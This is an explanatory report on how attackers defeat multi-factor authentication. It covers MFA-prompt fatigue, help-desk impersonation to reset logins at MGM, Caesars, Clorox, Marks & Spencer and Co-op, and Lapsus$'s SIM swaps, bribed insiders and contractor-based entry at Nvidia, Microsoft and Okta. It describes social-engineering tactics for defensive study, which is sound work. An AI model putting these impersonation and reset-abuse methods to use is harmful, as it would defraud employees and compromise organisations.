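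When an attacker with an employee's password starts a login, the attacker's screen shows a number, such as 47, that the employee must enter on their phone to approve the login. The employee cannot see the number, so they cannot approve the login by accident or to make the prompts stop. Sending more prompts doesn't help the attacker, because each login attempt has its own number.

Suppose the attacker also phones the employee, claims to be from IT, and tells them the number is 47. If the employee types it in, the attacker gets access. Weinert acknowledged that an attacker could pass on the number through another channel, but said the user shouldn't accept a number sent that way. The live relay described earlier also gets around number matching, because the fake page can show the employee the real number.

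If the Uber contractor just gave in to the prompts, number matching would have kept the attacker out. It would have helped less at Cisco, where the callers were already talking to the employee and could have read out the number. They would still have had to get the employee to type it in before the request expired, which would have given the employee another chance to become suspicious.

Weinert reported that number matching, together with extra details about the login, "eliminated" MFA fatigue attacks in studies at Microsoft's customers. That is plausible for blind approvals, given how number matching works. But the post gives no figures, and Microsoft tested the two measures together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

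The requirement to type the number seems to matter. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, tested a weaker design in which the user compares a code on the phone with one on the login screen and taps a button. The 65 participants each made 24 login attempts, half of them with mismatched codes. They approved 97% of the genuine logins, but also about half of the mismatched ones. Longer codes made no significant difference. Only 41.5% of participants said they always checked the code. The study did not test typing, but a user who has to type the number must at least look for it.

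### Location details and prompt limits

Microsoft added the application and an approximate location to its prompts, working out the location from the computer's internet address. These details can help a careful employee, but they are weak protection on their own. Tolbert's students ignored a location that was obviously wrong. An attacker can also make the location look right by connecting through a server near the target, as the Cyber Safety Review Board found some attackers did using commercial VPN services.

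A company can also limit how many prompts a login system sends before it locks the account. This would stop a run of 50 prompts, but judging by the Duo data, a limit of five would miss most of the successful attacks. Microsoft's more useful response is to treat an unapproved login from an unfamiliar place as a sign of a stolen password and make the user change it. The attacker then can't send any more prompts.

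Sending fewer prompts in ordinary use may help too. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) examined messages that tell people about a login without asking them to approve it. Over 90% of participants did not want one for every login, and the study recommends sending them only when something looks suspicious. Tolbert and colleagues advise companies to keep approval prompts rare enough that people read them.

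CISA treats number matching as an interim measure for organisations that cannot yet move to phishing-resistant methods such as FIDO2 keys. Microsoft later required number matching for everyone who receives push notifications through its Authenticator app, as ITPro reported in *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

### Prompt attacks in 2025 and 2026

Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, as cited by DomainTools, found repeated login prompts in 14% of social engineering incidents, phishing in 57% and pretexting in 30%. Number matching has evidently not ended these attacks, presumably because some companies still allow one-tap approval and some attackers persuade people to enter the number.

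Talos's figures for 2025 show attackers concentrating on the systems that control logins. Talos uses the term "MFA spray" for attacks that try many accounts. Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old* reports that software for managing logins and permissions was the target in 30% of these attacks, compared with 24% the year before. Attackers aimed 36% of the spraying at technology companies, which Talos puts down to predictable login habits and standardised systems there.

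Fraudulent registrations of MFA devices rose by 178% over the same period. Number matching does not stop an attacker whose own device is registered to the account. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* recommends lockout policies and good password habits to counter spray attacks, but stricter control over enrolment to counter fraudulent devices. Administrator-managed processes accounted for 77% of the fraudulent registrations, and user self-registration for 12%.

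## Callers who pose as employees to the help desk

An attacker can phone the help desk and ask for a new device to be registered on someone else's account. The account holder doesn't have to visit a fake page or approve a prompt, and may be asleep during the call. The attack depends on whether the agent believes the caller.

### What the agent can check

The caller gives an employee's name and says they can't log in because they have forgotten a password or replaced a phone. Help desks routinely get this request from real employees.

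Help desk agents commonly check a caller's identity by asking for something in the employee's record, such as a staff number, a date of birth or the name of the employee's manager. A right answer proves little, because professional networking sites often reveal who works for whom, and data thefts have exposed millions of birth dates. A staff number is harder to find, though an attacker can try to get it from the employee or from another agent in an earlier call. A leaked date of birth also stays useful to attackers for years, because the employee can't change it as they could a password.

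A caller's voice does little to help a help desk agent spot an impostor. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Scattered Spider's members lived in the United States and Britain, and that a CrowdStrike executive who had listened to one of the group's early calls described the accent as "mid-Atlantic". At a company with tens of thousands of staff, the agent has probably never spoken to the employee being impersonated, and so has nothing to compare the voice with.

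If the agent agrees to a full reset, they set a temporary password and read it out to the caller. They then remove the employee's old phone, the second proof of identity, from the account, so the identity provider requires a new one at the next login. The caller logs in with the temporary password and registers their own phone. Approval prompts then go to the caller, and the employee may learn of the change only when their own login fails.

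If one help desk agent can replace both proofs of identity in a single call, the account is protected only by that agent's judgement of a caller they don't know.

### MGM Resorts, September 2023

In September 2023, slot machines and websites stopped working at MGM Resorts, the largest casino operator on the Las Vegas Strip, and staff had to check hotel guests in by hand.

The widely repeated claim that a 10-minute phone call was enough to cause the MGM attack comes from the attackers, and was passed on by vx-underground, a collective of security researchers. According to TechTarget's *Okta*, vx-underground attributed the attack to Scattered Spider and to ALPHV, a gang that leases its ransomware to other criminals. ALPHV then posted a statement that took responsibility but dismissed as rumour the reports that American and British teenagers had broken in. Criminals like to make their victims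 look foolish, and MGM declined to discuss how the attackers got in, so the 10-minute figure is unconfirmed.

The evidence for the phone call itself is better. Okta, which supplied MGM's login system, told TechTarget that MGM was the fifth victim of a campaign it had warned customers about in August. In that campaign, callers asked IT service desks to reset every MFA method on the accounts of highly privileged users. Okta thought the callers either already had the passwords or could manipulate the target company's directory of accounts, so they needed the help desk only to get past MFA. ALPHV's claim that the attackers had taken over MGM's Okta super administrator accounts, which manage logins for the whole company, fits this pattern.

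MGM's October filing to the US financial regulator, MGM Resorts (2023), confirms the damage but does not describe how the attackers got in or mention a ransom or ransomware. In it, MGM says that it detected the problem and shut down its own systems to protect customer information. ALPHV said that it deployed ransomware on 11 September, after MGM's representatives failed to respond to a ransom request. Both accounts could be true, in which case it is hard to tell how much of the disruption came from the ransomware and how much from the shutdown.

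On 19 September, just over a week after the disruption began, MGM said that its gaming floors and resort services were "operating normally". On 5 October, it was still restoring the last of the systems that guests use.

MGM estimated that the attack had reduced earnings at its Las Vegas and regional properties by about $100 million. *MGM Resort's devastating computer hacking* (Palmeri, 2023) reported the figure as lost profit. Guests could not book through the website or app for part of September, when 88% of rooms were full, compared with 93% a year earlier. Fees for consultants, lawyers and other advisers added less than $10 million. MGM believed its insurance would cover both the lost earnings and the fees, and did not expect a material effect on its results for the year.

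The attackers also copied customer data on 11 September, although MGM did not establish this until about 29 September, according to its *Notice of Data Breach* (2023). The data covered some customers who had dealt with the company before March 2019. It included names, contact details, dates of birth and driving licence numbers and, for a limited number of people, Social Security or passport numbers. MGM did not believe the attackers had obtained passwords, bank details or card numbers. It later agreed to pay $45 million to settle customers' lawsuits over this theft and an earlier one in 2019.

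### Caesars, three weeks earlier

Caesars Entertainment, another large casino company, was one of the four victims in Okta's August warning. Caesars Entertainment's *Form 8-K* (2023) describes a social engineering attack on "an outsourced IT support vendor" and states that the company had taken steps to make sure the vendor corrected its practices.

Caesars Entertainment noticed the attack quickly but did not stop the attackers from copying its data. The first unauthorised access was on 18 August 2023, according to a notice published by the Office of the Maine Attorney General. The company's *Notice of Data Security Incident*, a letter to Maryland's attorney general, says that it identified suspicious activity the next day. The attackers began copying data on about 23 August, four days later. Caesars says it activated its response plan quickly, but its first measures evidently did not shut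 the attackers out. On 7 September it confirmed that they had obtained its loyalty programme database, which included driving licence or Social Security numbers for many members.

The casinos, hotels and betting apps kept running throughout. SiliconANGLE (2023) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the attackers had demanded $30 million not to leak the data and that Caesars had paid about half. A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal put the payment at "tens of millions of dollars". Caesars did not mention a payment in its filing. It said only that it had "taken steps to ensure that the stolen data is deleted" and that it could not guarantee this.

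Caesars reportedly paid and stayed open, while MGM, according to ALPHV, ignored the demand, and it lost a week's normal business. This doesn't show that paying kept Caesars open, because the reports describe a threat to publish data, and none says the attackers had encrypted Caesars' systems or were about to.

### The recorded calls at Clorox

On 11 August 2023, a week before the Caesars intrusion, someone phoned the help desk of Clorox, the American company best known for bleach. The calls were recorded, and Clorox quoted them in a lawsuit it filed in July 2025 against Cognizant, the IT services company that had run the help desk for a decade.

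The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* reports the lawsuit's allegations. The caller asked for a new Okta password. When the agent told the caller to connect to Clorox's VPN first, the caller said they had no password for that either, and the agent reset both. The caller then said their Microsoft MFA wasn't working, and the agent reset that too. Later the same day, the caller got the MFA and the Okta password reset again and had the help desk change the phone number that received login codes by text.

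Once inside, the attacker looked for a more useful account and chose that of an employee in IT security. The attacker phoned again, posing as this second employee, and got the same kinds of reset. More than one agent took these calls, so the complaint can't be about a single careless person.

The longer extracts in Anderson's *After $380M hack, Clorox sues its "service desk" vendor* (2025) show agents who were polite and eager to solve the problem, as a real employee would have wanted. One apologised for a long hold, read out a password made up of the company's name and a few obvious characters, and offered to stay on the line while the caller tried it.

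Clorox says that from January 2023 its rules required agents to send callers to MyID, a tool for verifying identity and resetting passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the caller's username and manager's name, then email both the employee and the manager about the reset. According to the complaint, the agents did not verify the caller and sent no emails.

A caller who had done some research could probably have answered the fallback questions. The emails were a better safeguard because they would have reached two people who knew that the employee had not asked for a reset, perhaps before the attacker got to the second account.

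Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours. It still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand, and it reported 6% lower sales volume over the following six months. It claims $380 million in damages, including $49 million spent on repairs, and has received $100 million from insurers. Carrier Management (2025) lists Clorox among Scattered Spider's victims that August, although The Record noted that no group had claimed the attack.

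Cognizant told The Record that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It called Clorox's internal security system "inept". In these statements, Cognizant disputes who was responsible for the damage but does not address what the agents said on the tapes. Clorox chose which extracts to quote, and large parts of the public complaint are redacted.

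Both companies may have a point. If the transcripts are representative, the agents ignored a clear rule. But Clorox's systems let an outside contractor's agent replace the login of someone in IT security, with only that rule to prevent it. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case go ahead (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

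### Marks & Spencer and Co-op, April 2025

The people who attacked the British retailer Marks & Spencer seem to have prepared more carefully. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the attackers got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation", and that a third party was involved in the entry. He said they "appeared as an individual, with their details", rather than simply asking someone to change a password.

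Norman had an interest in stressing the attackers' skill, because a crude trick would reflect worse on his company. But his description is plausible, because attackers can easily collect such details. If the impostor had the right details, an agent who asked all the standard questions would have heard correct answers.

Marks & Spencer took security seriously by ordinary measures. Over two or three years it had trebled its cybersecurity staff to 80 and doubled its security spending, and it used two-factor logins. To explain how the attackers still got in, Norman said that about 50,000 people work on its systems, including shop staff and contractors, and that an attacker has to be lucky with only one of them.

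The company discovered the intrusion on 19 April, Easter Saturday. The intruders first contacted it about a week after they got in. Norman believed that whoever started the attack had worked with DragonForce, a ransomware operation. He would not tell MPs whether the company had paid a ransom, but he was sceptical of what a payment would achieve. By the time attackers reveal themselves, he said, the systems are already compromised and the company will have to rebuild them anyway.

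Marks & Spencer shut down many systems itself to contain the attack, and more than half were unaffected even at its height. Online clothing orders stopped for seven weeks, according to Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026). Norman put the loss from online trading at roughly £10 million of profit a week, which comes to about £70 million over seven weeks, well short of the £300 million total the company expected. Much of the rest came from wasted food and marked-down clothes, because staff could not use the stock management systems.

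The final accounts are close to that estimate. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show adjusted profit falling from £881.1 million to £671.4 million, the latter including £100 million of insurance money. Without the insurance, the fall would have been about £310 million, though the attack may not have caused all of it. Adjusted profit also excludes £131.3 million in costs related to the incident.

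Attackers also got into the Co-op, a British grocery, funeral and insurance group, that April. They stole the data of all 6.5 million members, according to City AM's *Co-op takes £126m knock from cyber attack as boss quits* (2026). Co-op (2026) said it had restricted its own systems to contain the threat, and estimated that the attack cost it £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit. Of the £107 million, £86 million was lost margin and £21 million was one-off costs (Retail Times, 2026). The group went from an underlying operating profit of £131 million to a loss of £35 million, and the attack accounts for about half of the change.

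MGM, Clorox, Marks & Spencer and Co-op all deliberately took systems offline or restricted them. An intruder who got in through a reset has a valid account and may have created others, so the company can't easily tell which logins to trust. Shutting everything down is crude, but it may be the only quick response, so one wrongly granted reset can cost far more than the data or ransom the attackers wanted.

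### How the calls have changed

The FBI, CISA and their foreign partners issued the latest revision of their Scattered Spider advisory on 29 July 2025, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published it a day later. The revision draws on FBI investigations up to June 2025, so it covers the period of the British attacks.

The original FBI and CISA advisory of November 2023 already mentioned calls to help desks, as the last step in a longer sequence. The attackers first sent phishing emails and texts widely, carried out SIM swaps against people who responded, and identified which of those people had the most valuable accounts. They then phoned the help desk.

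In the 2025 version, the attackers have moved from broad phishing to researching chosen employees, particularly those with elevated access. They use business websites, social media, commercial intelligence tools and leaked databases. The FBI and CISA report that they often spread the deception over several calls. They first find out what the help desk requires for a reset, then call employees and help desks to collect those details for one person. In the last call, they ask for the reset.

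Spreading an attack over several calls makes each call look more innocent. A caller who asks how resets work is not asking for anything secret, and the agent who takes the final call may know nothing about the earlier ones. Security questions can also help the attacker, because a caller who hears one learns what to find out before calling again.

The attackers also use impersonation after they get in. They search the company's Slack, Teams and email for signs that someone has noticed them, and they frequently join the conference calls where staff discuss how to remove them. In some cases they create new user accounts for this purpose and back them up with fake social media profiles. During an emergency, a large company may have dozens of people on such a call, including outside consultants, and few of them will know everyone else.

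The advisory gives no counts, so it can't show how often help desks refuse these callers. It recommends phishing-resistant MFA, which doesn't stop a caller who claims to have lost their security key.

### Why agents say yes

Companies hire help desk agents to solve problems, so to an agent, a call has gone well if the caller can log in by the end. Help desks commonly track call length and caller satisfaction, and careful identity checks make calls longer and callers less satisfied. The Clorox transcripts don't show what targets the agents had, but an agent who apologises to an impostor for the wait is clearly trying to give good service.

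Agents' suspicions are also nearly always wrong. Suppose a help desk handles 10,000 reset requests and one of them comes from an attacker. Even if its agents always suspected the attacker and wrongly suspected only 2% of genuine callers, refusing everyone they suspected would turn away about 200 real employees to stop one impostor. No manager would tolerate that for long unless the agents had a quick way to check a caller's identity.

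Agents also learn from experience to expect trouble when they refuse a reset, but not when they grant one. A director who can't work because the help desk refused a reset will complain the same day, while an agent who grants one to an impostor may never hear of the call again. The effect is probably strongest for requests involving senior staff and administrators, whose accounts attackers most want.

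Outsourcing makes these problems worse. A contractor's agent may work in another country, serve several clients with different rules, and never meet anyone from the company whose accounts they reset. A supplier was involved in the attacks on Caesars, Clorox and Marks & Spencer. But bringing the work back in-house would not solve these problems, because at a company with 50,000 users an in-house agent wouldn't recognise most callers either.

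A contract also divides responsibility between the client, which writes the rules, and the contractor, which trains and supervises the people who are supposed to follow them. Clorox's service desk manager met Cognizant's managers every week to discuss the procedures. Clorox says Cognizant repeatedly assured it that the agents were following them, but a few test calls would have been a better check than these assurances and meetings.

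## How Lapsus$ entered Nvidia, Microsoft and Okta

In the first three months of 2022, the group Lapsus$ leaked data from the chipmaker Nvidia, published source code from Microsoft, and posted screenshots from inside a support tool at Okta, the identity provider. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that several of the group's eight to ten known members were minors. The Board asked how companies would fare against organised criminals or hostile governments if such a loose group could get into some of the best-defended companies in the world.

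The three victims disclosed very different amounts of detail. Okta published a timeline accurate to the minute. Microsoft wrote one paragraph about its own case, and Nvidia's public statement described what the attackers took but not how they got in.

### A gang with an audience

Lapsus$ ran a public channel on the messaging app Telegram, with tens of thousands of followers. It announced its attacks there, advertised for insiders, made demands of its victims and held polls on who to attack next. Researchers began tracking the group under that name in late 2021, when most of its targets were in South America. That December it attacked Brazil's health ministry and reportedly deleted the country's COVID-19 vaccination database.

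Lapsus$ claimed it only wanted money. The Board thought that notoriety, amusement and ideology were also plausible motives, and noted that the group often demanded payment but rarely followed up. The FBI told the Board it had found no evidence that anyone had paid Lapsus$ a ransom, while other experts said that some victims had paid. The Board found no link to any government.

Investigators learned an unusual amount about the group's methods because it was so open, but this also means that part of the evidence is boasting meant to impress an audience.

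The Board saw no zero-days, and the attackers generally used well-known tools that other people had built. Robert Joyce, who sat on the Board, wrote of "surprisingly low-cost and well-known techniques" (Joyce (2023), in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks*). But the group understood well how large companies work, including who resets passwords, which contractors have access, and how staff respond to an emergency.

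### Buying a login

Lapsus$ could often buy a working login instead of tricking someone. Microsoft (2022), which tracked the group as DEV-0537, found that it bought passwords and session tokens on criminal forums. The group also stole them with an infostealer called Redline, and searched public code repositories for passwords that programmers had left there.

A stolen session token let the group skip the MFA login. With only a password, it relied on repeated approval prompts.

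The Board estimated that an attacker with little skill could start this kind of attack for a few thousand dollars. It cited the security company Recorded Future, which saw the number of logins stolen by infostealer malware and offered for sale rise by 600% during 2022. Some of the attackers paid initial access brokers with cryptocurrency they had stolen or extorted from earlier victims.

Lapsus$ also targeted employees' personal accounts. People often use a personal email address or phone number to recover a work account, so an attacker who controls either can reset the work password. Microsoft found that the group did this in some cases and also searched the personal accounts for work logins. A company's security team normally can't monitor employees' personal email, so it would see only the reset.

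### SIM swaps through phone companies' own tools

Lapsus$ often carried out SIM swaps itself, without persuading a phone company's staff to move the number. It took over the account of one of the phone company's employees or contractors, then used the company's customer management software to move the numbers it wanted.

Lapsus$ needed personal information, such as names, phone numbers and phone account details, to choose and impersonate victims. Some members sought it by posing as police and sending online services fake emergency requests for user data. American law allows these services to hand over data immediately when a government agency reports a threat to life. The Board found that attackers made such requests more convincing with official logos and hijacked government email addresses. It also found that researchers were tracking at least 112 domains that attackers had used to send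 the requests.

This is another form of pretexting, and the employee who receives the request is in a worse position than a help desk agent. Someone could die if the employee refuses a real request, and the Board found that many companies had no reliable way to check who had sent one.

The best evidence of scale comes from a British criminal case, the Court of Appeal's *Arion Kurtaj v R* (2025). It describes an attack on BT and its mobile operator EE in which the group moved more than 900 phone numbers to eSIMs (SIMs built into a phone that a network can reprogram remotely) and used them in 29 handsets. The group then got into customers' online accounts and took money and cryptocurrency. One teenager took nearly $100,000 from EE customers' cryptocurrency wallets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Teens Found Responsible For Lapsus$ Cyber-Attacks*. The attackers also demanded $4 million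 from the company for the internal files they had stolen.

Lapsus$ used its access to a US phone company to target phone numbers belonging to staff of the FBI and the Department of Defense. The attempt failed because those accounts had extra protection. The evidence comes from screenshots that the attackers shared privately and a journalist later published.

Phone companies could evidently prevent their own tools from being used to swap a number when they thought the customer was important enough. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended letting every customer lock their number against SIM swaps. If the person requesting a swap lacked adequate identification, it suggested delaying the swap by up to 24 hours so that the company could notify the account holder and give them time to object.

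A delay would also inconvenience honest customers, who would make up nearly all of those waiting, as they do with help desk resets. Phone companies told the Board that they have to serve people who have lost their identity documents, are travelling abroad or are escaping domestic abuse, and may urgently need a working phone.

### Recruiting insiders

Lapsus$ advertised for insiders on its public channel and offered $20,000 a week for SIM swaps. That may have been well above the usual price, as the Board heard of shop employees who did swaps for as little as $500 to $1,000. If that was the price of a single swap, $20,000 would have bought 20 to 40. The group may have chosen such a large figure partly for publicity.

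Phone shops were a good place to recruit. The Board said the jobs typically paid little and involved little vetting, and that some staff were minors. An employee who lost one job for helping criminals could move to another company without the new employer finding out.

Microsoft confirmed that Lapsus$ sometimes got into organisations by paying their employees, or employees of their suppliers or business partners, but did not say how often. An accomplice could hand over a password and approve the login prompt, or install remote-control software on a work computer. With that software, the attacker would be working from a company computer, so a rule that only company computers may connect would not keep them out.

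When an employee approves an attacker's login prompt, the record looks the same whether the employee was bribed or worn down by repeated prompts. Investigators may not be able to tell which happened unless they find a payment or a confession, and a bribed employee has good reason to claim to have been fooled. Some intrusions that companies attribute to deception may therefore have involved a bribe.

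### Entry through outsourced support

Attackers also reached their targets through the outside firms that handle support and data entry, which the Board calls business process outsourcers. Some organisations the Board interviewed had never included these contractors in their security planning. A client might vet its own staff carefully and give them managed laptops, while the contractor's staff did similar work under looser rules. Most contracts did not clearly set out who was responsible for preventing or responding to an attack. Clients that tried to check their contractors' security afterwards found it difficult and had few ways to hold the contractors to account.

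Clients also can't count on being told when a supplier is breached. The Board cited a Ponemon Institute survey in which only 34% of respondents believed that a supplier would tell them. More than half reported a breach in the previous 12 months that had started at a supplier. These figures are approximate because they rely on opinion and recollection, but Okta's experience in 2022 fits them well.

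### Nvidia: a large leak and an unexplained entry

In February 2022, Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and began publishing it. Nvidia confirmed that the attackers had taken employees' login details and some proprietary information, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. The company had found no evidence of ransomware and expected no disruption to its business.

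SecurityWeek reported that Lapsus$ claimed to have more than a terabyte of data. According to the Board's report, the group released about 150 gigabytes, so it either kept the rest or exaggerated how much it had.

The leak included more than 70,000 employee email addresses and password hashes, according to Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach*. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that a computer can check but can't directly reverse. An attacker can guess passwords, scramble each guess the same way and look for a match. Hackers cracked many of the Nvidia hashes and circulated the passwords.

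The attackers also took two code-signing certificates, which Nvidia used to mark software as its own. Criminals later signed malicious files with them, so a computer might treat the files as genuine Nvidia software. Changing employees' passwords would not prevent this, and the potential victims included people with no connection to Nvidia.

In an unusual demand, the group told Nvidia to remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its products, and threatened to release confidential data if the company refused. When this failed, the group offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. The Board could not establish whether anyone bought it.

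It is much less clear how the attackers got in. Nvidia did not describe the entry in its statement. More detailed evidence came out at the trial of Arion Kurtaj, a British teenager whom prosecutors called a leading figure in Lapsus$. Nvidia's senior director for software product security gave evidence, and jurors saw an internal report on the attack. They also saw online chats that, according to the prosecution, showed the group planning and carrying out its crimes. On appeal, the argument over Nvidia's report was about whether jurors should have seen the anonymous chat messages in it, so the Court of Appeal did not need to settle how the attackers entered the company.

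Kurtaj was unfit to plead, so the jury decided only whether he had done the acts, and found that he had. A judge gave him an indefinite hospital order (City of London Police, 2023). In September 2025 the appeal judges upheld the findings that he had hacked Nvidia, Uber and Rockstar Games, although they thought it unfair that jurors had heard about his earlier convictions (Crosby, 2025, *'Digital Bandit' Loses Appeal Against Hacking Spree Findings*). The findings support Uber's view that Lapsus$ was responsible for its 2022 intrusion.

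Lapsus$ most likely entered Nvidia by buying a login or deceiving an employee, but this is an inference from how the group usually worked in its other attacks. Nvidia is therefore a weaker example of social engineering than its frequent appearance in lists of such cases suggests.

### Microsoft: one account and some source code

In March 2022, Lapsus$ claimed to have broken into Microsoft and published what it said was the company's source code. The Board's report describes about 37 gigabytes of code from more than 250 projects.

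Microsoft confirmed the theft that week in a post about the group's methods. The attackers had taken over a single account with limited access and copied some source code. Microsoft said the activity it observed involved no customer code or data.

Lapsus$'s love of publicity seems to have hurt it at Microsoft. The group announced the intrusion during the attack, which led Microsoft's security team to act faster and interrupt it. The team was already investigating the account and might have caught the attackers anyway.

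Microsoft also said that it does not rely on keeping its code secret for security, and that seeing the code does not increase risk. This is reasonable, since many secure programs are open source, but only if the code contains no passwords or access keys. The same post says Lapsus$ searched its victims' code repositories for these. Microsoft did not report finding any in the stolen code.

Microsoft wrote only that the methods used against it matched those described in the rest of its post, which include infostealers, bought passwords, bribed employees, SIM swaps and calls to help desks. The company has therefore confirmed that the attackers used some kind of employee-style login, but not that they deceived anyone to get it.

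### Okta: through a contractor towards its customers

Okta supplies the login system for thousands of organisations, so an attacker who controlled it might reach many of them at once. In January 2022, Lapsus$ tried to enter Okta through Sitel, a company that provided it with customer support staff. The Board called this a "three-stage supply chain attack", in which the attackers would use Sitel to reach Okta, and Okta to reach its customers, who were the real targets.

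The first full account from Okta (2022), published on 23 March, gives the sequence in universal time:

- **16 January:** The attacker had access to Sitel's systems from this date.
- **20 January, 23:18:** Okta received an alert that someone in a new location had added a password to a Sitel support engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the MFA prompt, so the attacker could not log in.
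- **21 January, 00:28:** Okta ended the engineer's sessions and suspended the account, 70 minutes after the alert. Later that day it passed technical evidence to Sitel, which had hired a forensic firm.
- **17 March:** Okta received a summary of the firm's findings from Sitel.
- **22 March, 03:30:** Lapsus$ posted its screenshots. Okta received the full forensic report about nine hours later.

Okta had blocked the attempt on the engineer's account, but the attacker had also gained remote control of a Sitel engineer's computer. Okta compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop left open in a coffee shop. The computer was already logged in to Okta's tools, so the attacker didn't need a password or a second proof of identity.

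The most important of these tools was an internal application called SuperUser, which support engineers used to help customers. Despite its name, it did not let an engineer create or delete users, or download a customer's database. Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) explains that an engineer could trigger a password reset but could not choose or see the new password. To use a reset, an attacker would also have needed access to the user's email.

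The Okta tool's design was much safer than the one at Clorox, where help desk agents could read out a new password to a caller. An intruder could have annoyed Okta users with repeated resets, but could not have logged in as them with the tool alone.

#### From 366 customers to two

Okta first said that the attack could have affected at most 366 customers, about 2.5% of the total. It went through more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose Okta system any Sitel employee had opened between 16 and 21 January. The figure was an upper limit because nearly all of this access was ordinary support work.

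In April, Okta (2022) published the conclusions of a second forensic investigation, which it had commissioned itself. The attacker had controlled one computer for 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January. In that time they opened two customers' systems in SuperUser and viewed some information in other applications such as Slack. They did not manage to change any settings, reset any passwords or log in directly to any Okta account.

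Okta's low final count of affected customers is believable, even though the company had an interest in keeping it low. Okta gave the forensic report to every customer it had first counted as possibly affected, along with that customer's logs, so they could check the findings against their own records. Lapsus$ also liked to show off, and would probably have published something more damaging than screenshots if it could.

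#### Two months of silence

The criticism of Okta was mostly about its delay in notifying customers. Okta began to notify them about two months after the first alert, and only after the attackers had made the intrusion public. The Board cites a *Forbes* article whose headline describes "fury" at the delay.

Okta said in its defence that in January it knew only that it had blocked an attempt on one account and that Sitel was investigating. But it admitted that it had made a mistake, that it was "ultimately responsible" for its contractor, and that it should have pressed Sitel harder for information. It also regretted not acting faster on the summary it received on 17 March, although that summary did not include the screenshots.

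Okta should have told customers sooner, even though only two turned out to be affected. In January nobody at Okta knew the number would be so small, and customers who knew about the problem could have checked their own logs for unexpected resets. Okta had also insisted that its service "has not been breached". This was accurate in that nobody had broken into its servers or taken over an Okta account, but it would have done little to reassure the two customers whose systems an intruder had accessed.

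Okta ended its contract with Sitel. It also decided to manage the computers of any contractor who used its support tools, so that it could investigate an incident without waiting for another company's report. That wait had caused the delay, and Okta would have been just as dependent on its next contractor if it had only replaced Sitel.

Okta's accounts do not explain how the attacker first got into Sitel. They record only one attempt to trick a person, the MFA prompt on 20 January, which failed because the engineer didn't accept it.

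### Who kept the attackers out

Some Lapsus$ attacks failed. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the organisations that resisted best had several layers of defence, so one stolen login was not enough. Those that used FIDO2 security keys did best, and number matching helped others. Quick detection of odd account activity and training that covered this kind of attacker also helped. One company trained its agents with realistic phone calls.

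Expensive software that protects individual computers did not stop social engineering. Such software mostly looks for malicious programs, and an attacker with a valid login may not need any. Some companies also weakened their security by cutting costs, for example by letting employees work on their own computers. Attackers broke into these personal devices and used them to reach company systems.

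After an intrusion, Lapsus$ often joined its victims' emergency calls, and in one case it took over a shared screen and deleted systems while the staff watched. Companies that had set up beforehand a separate way to communicate could plan their response without the attackers listening.

These findings are plausible, but they rest on interviews rather than measurements. The Board did not publish how many attacks failed, or what share of the companies with security keys stayed safe. A company that buys security keys for everyone probably also has better monitoring and more staff, so it is hard to tell how much the keys contributed. Some of the companies that stayed safe may also have faced less determined attacks.

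The Board's sample also has gaps. It heard from nearly 40 organisations and individuals, and used about 130 public sources. It approached victims that had already disclosed an attack, so it would have missed any that had not. Some of those it approached refused to take part, and it had no power to compel them. Its leaders urged Congress to give it limited subpoena power. The Board also agreed not to name victims without their permission unless the case was already public, so much of its report describes "a technology company" or "a telecommunications provider". Readers can identify Nvidia and Microsoft mainly from the news articles in its footnotes.

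The Cyber Safety Review Board published its report in August 2023. The Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) cites attacks in September 2023, the month of the MGM intrusion, as further support for the report's recommendations. Lapsus$ had been inactive for about a year by then, but other groups were using much the same methods.

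## How one login becomes control of a company

An employee who falls for a fake IT call often has only an ordinary account, but it still gives an intruder access to a good deal of company data and a place from which to look for a more powerful account. The first account may be enough to steal documents, but shutting a company down usually requires an administrator account.

### What the first account opens

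Attackers usually start by making sure they can get back in, often by registering their own MFA device. The identity provider may email the employee about the new device, but an intruder who can open the employee's mailbox can delete the message. *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, recommends logging such deletions. The FBI and CISA found that Scattered Spider also installs remote-management tools, which IT staff normally use to control computers from a distance. These give the attackers another way back in.

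Single sign-on then gives the intruder the same access to connected services as the employee. Larsen and colleagues found that UNC6671 moved from Microsoft's document stores to services such as Zendesk, which holds customer support tickets, and Salesforce. In several cases the attackers searched the company's files for "confidential" and "SSN" (Social Security number). In its typical ransom note, the group also claims to have a copy of the staff directory, with mobile numbers, job titles and reporting lines. The claim is part of a threat and may be exaggerated, but a directory like that would make the next round of calls much easier.

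Some companies now have an internal AI assistant that can search their documents. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) warns that an intruder with a stolen login could ask the assistant for administrators' instructions or a map of the network. In the report's example, an insider used the company's assistant to research internal systems and write a script for disrupting them. The investigators thought the insider probably couldn't have done as much damage without the assistant.

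### How intruders reach administrator accounts

Intruders often find an administrator's password written down. The Cyber Safety Review Board found administrator passwords in a spreadsheet, Amazon cloud access keys in Slack, and instructions for reaching source code in an internal knowledge base. Staff write these things down because their colleagues need them.

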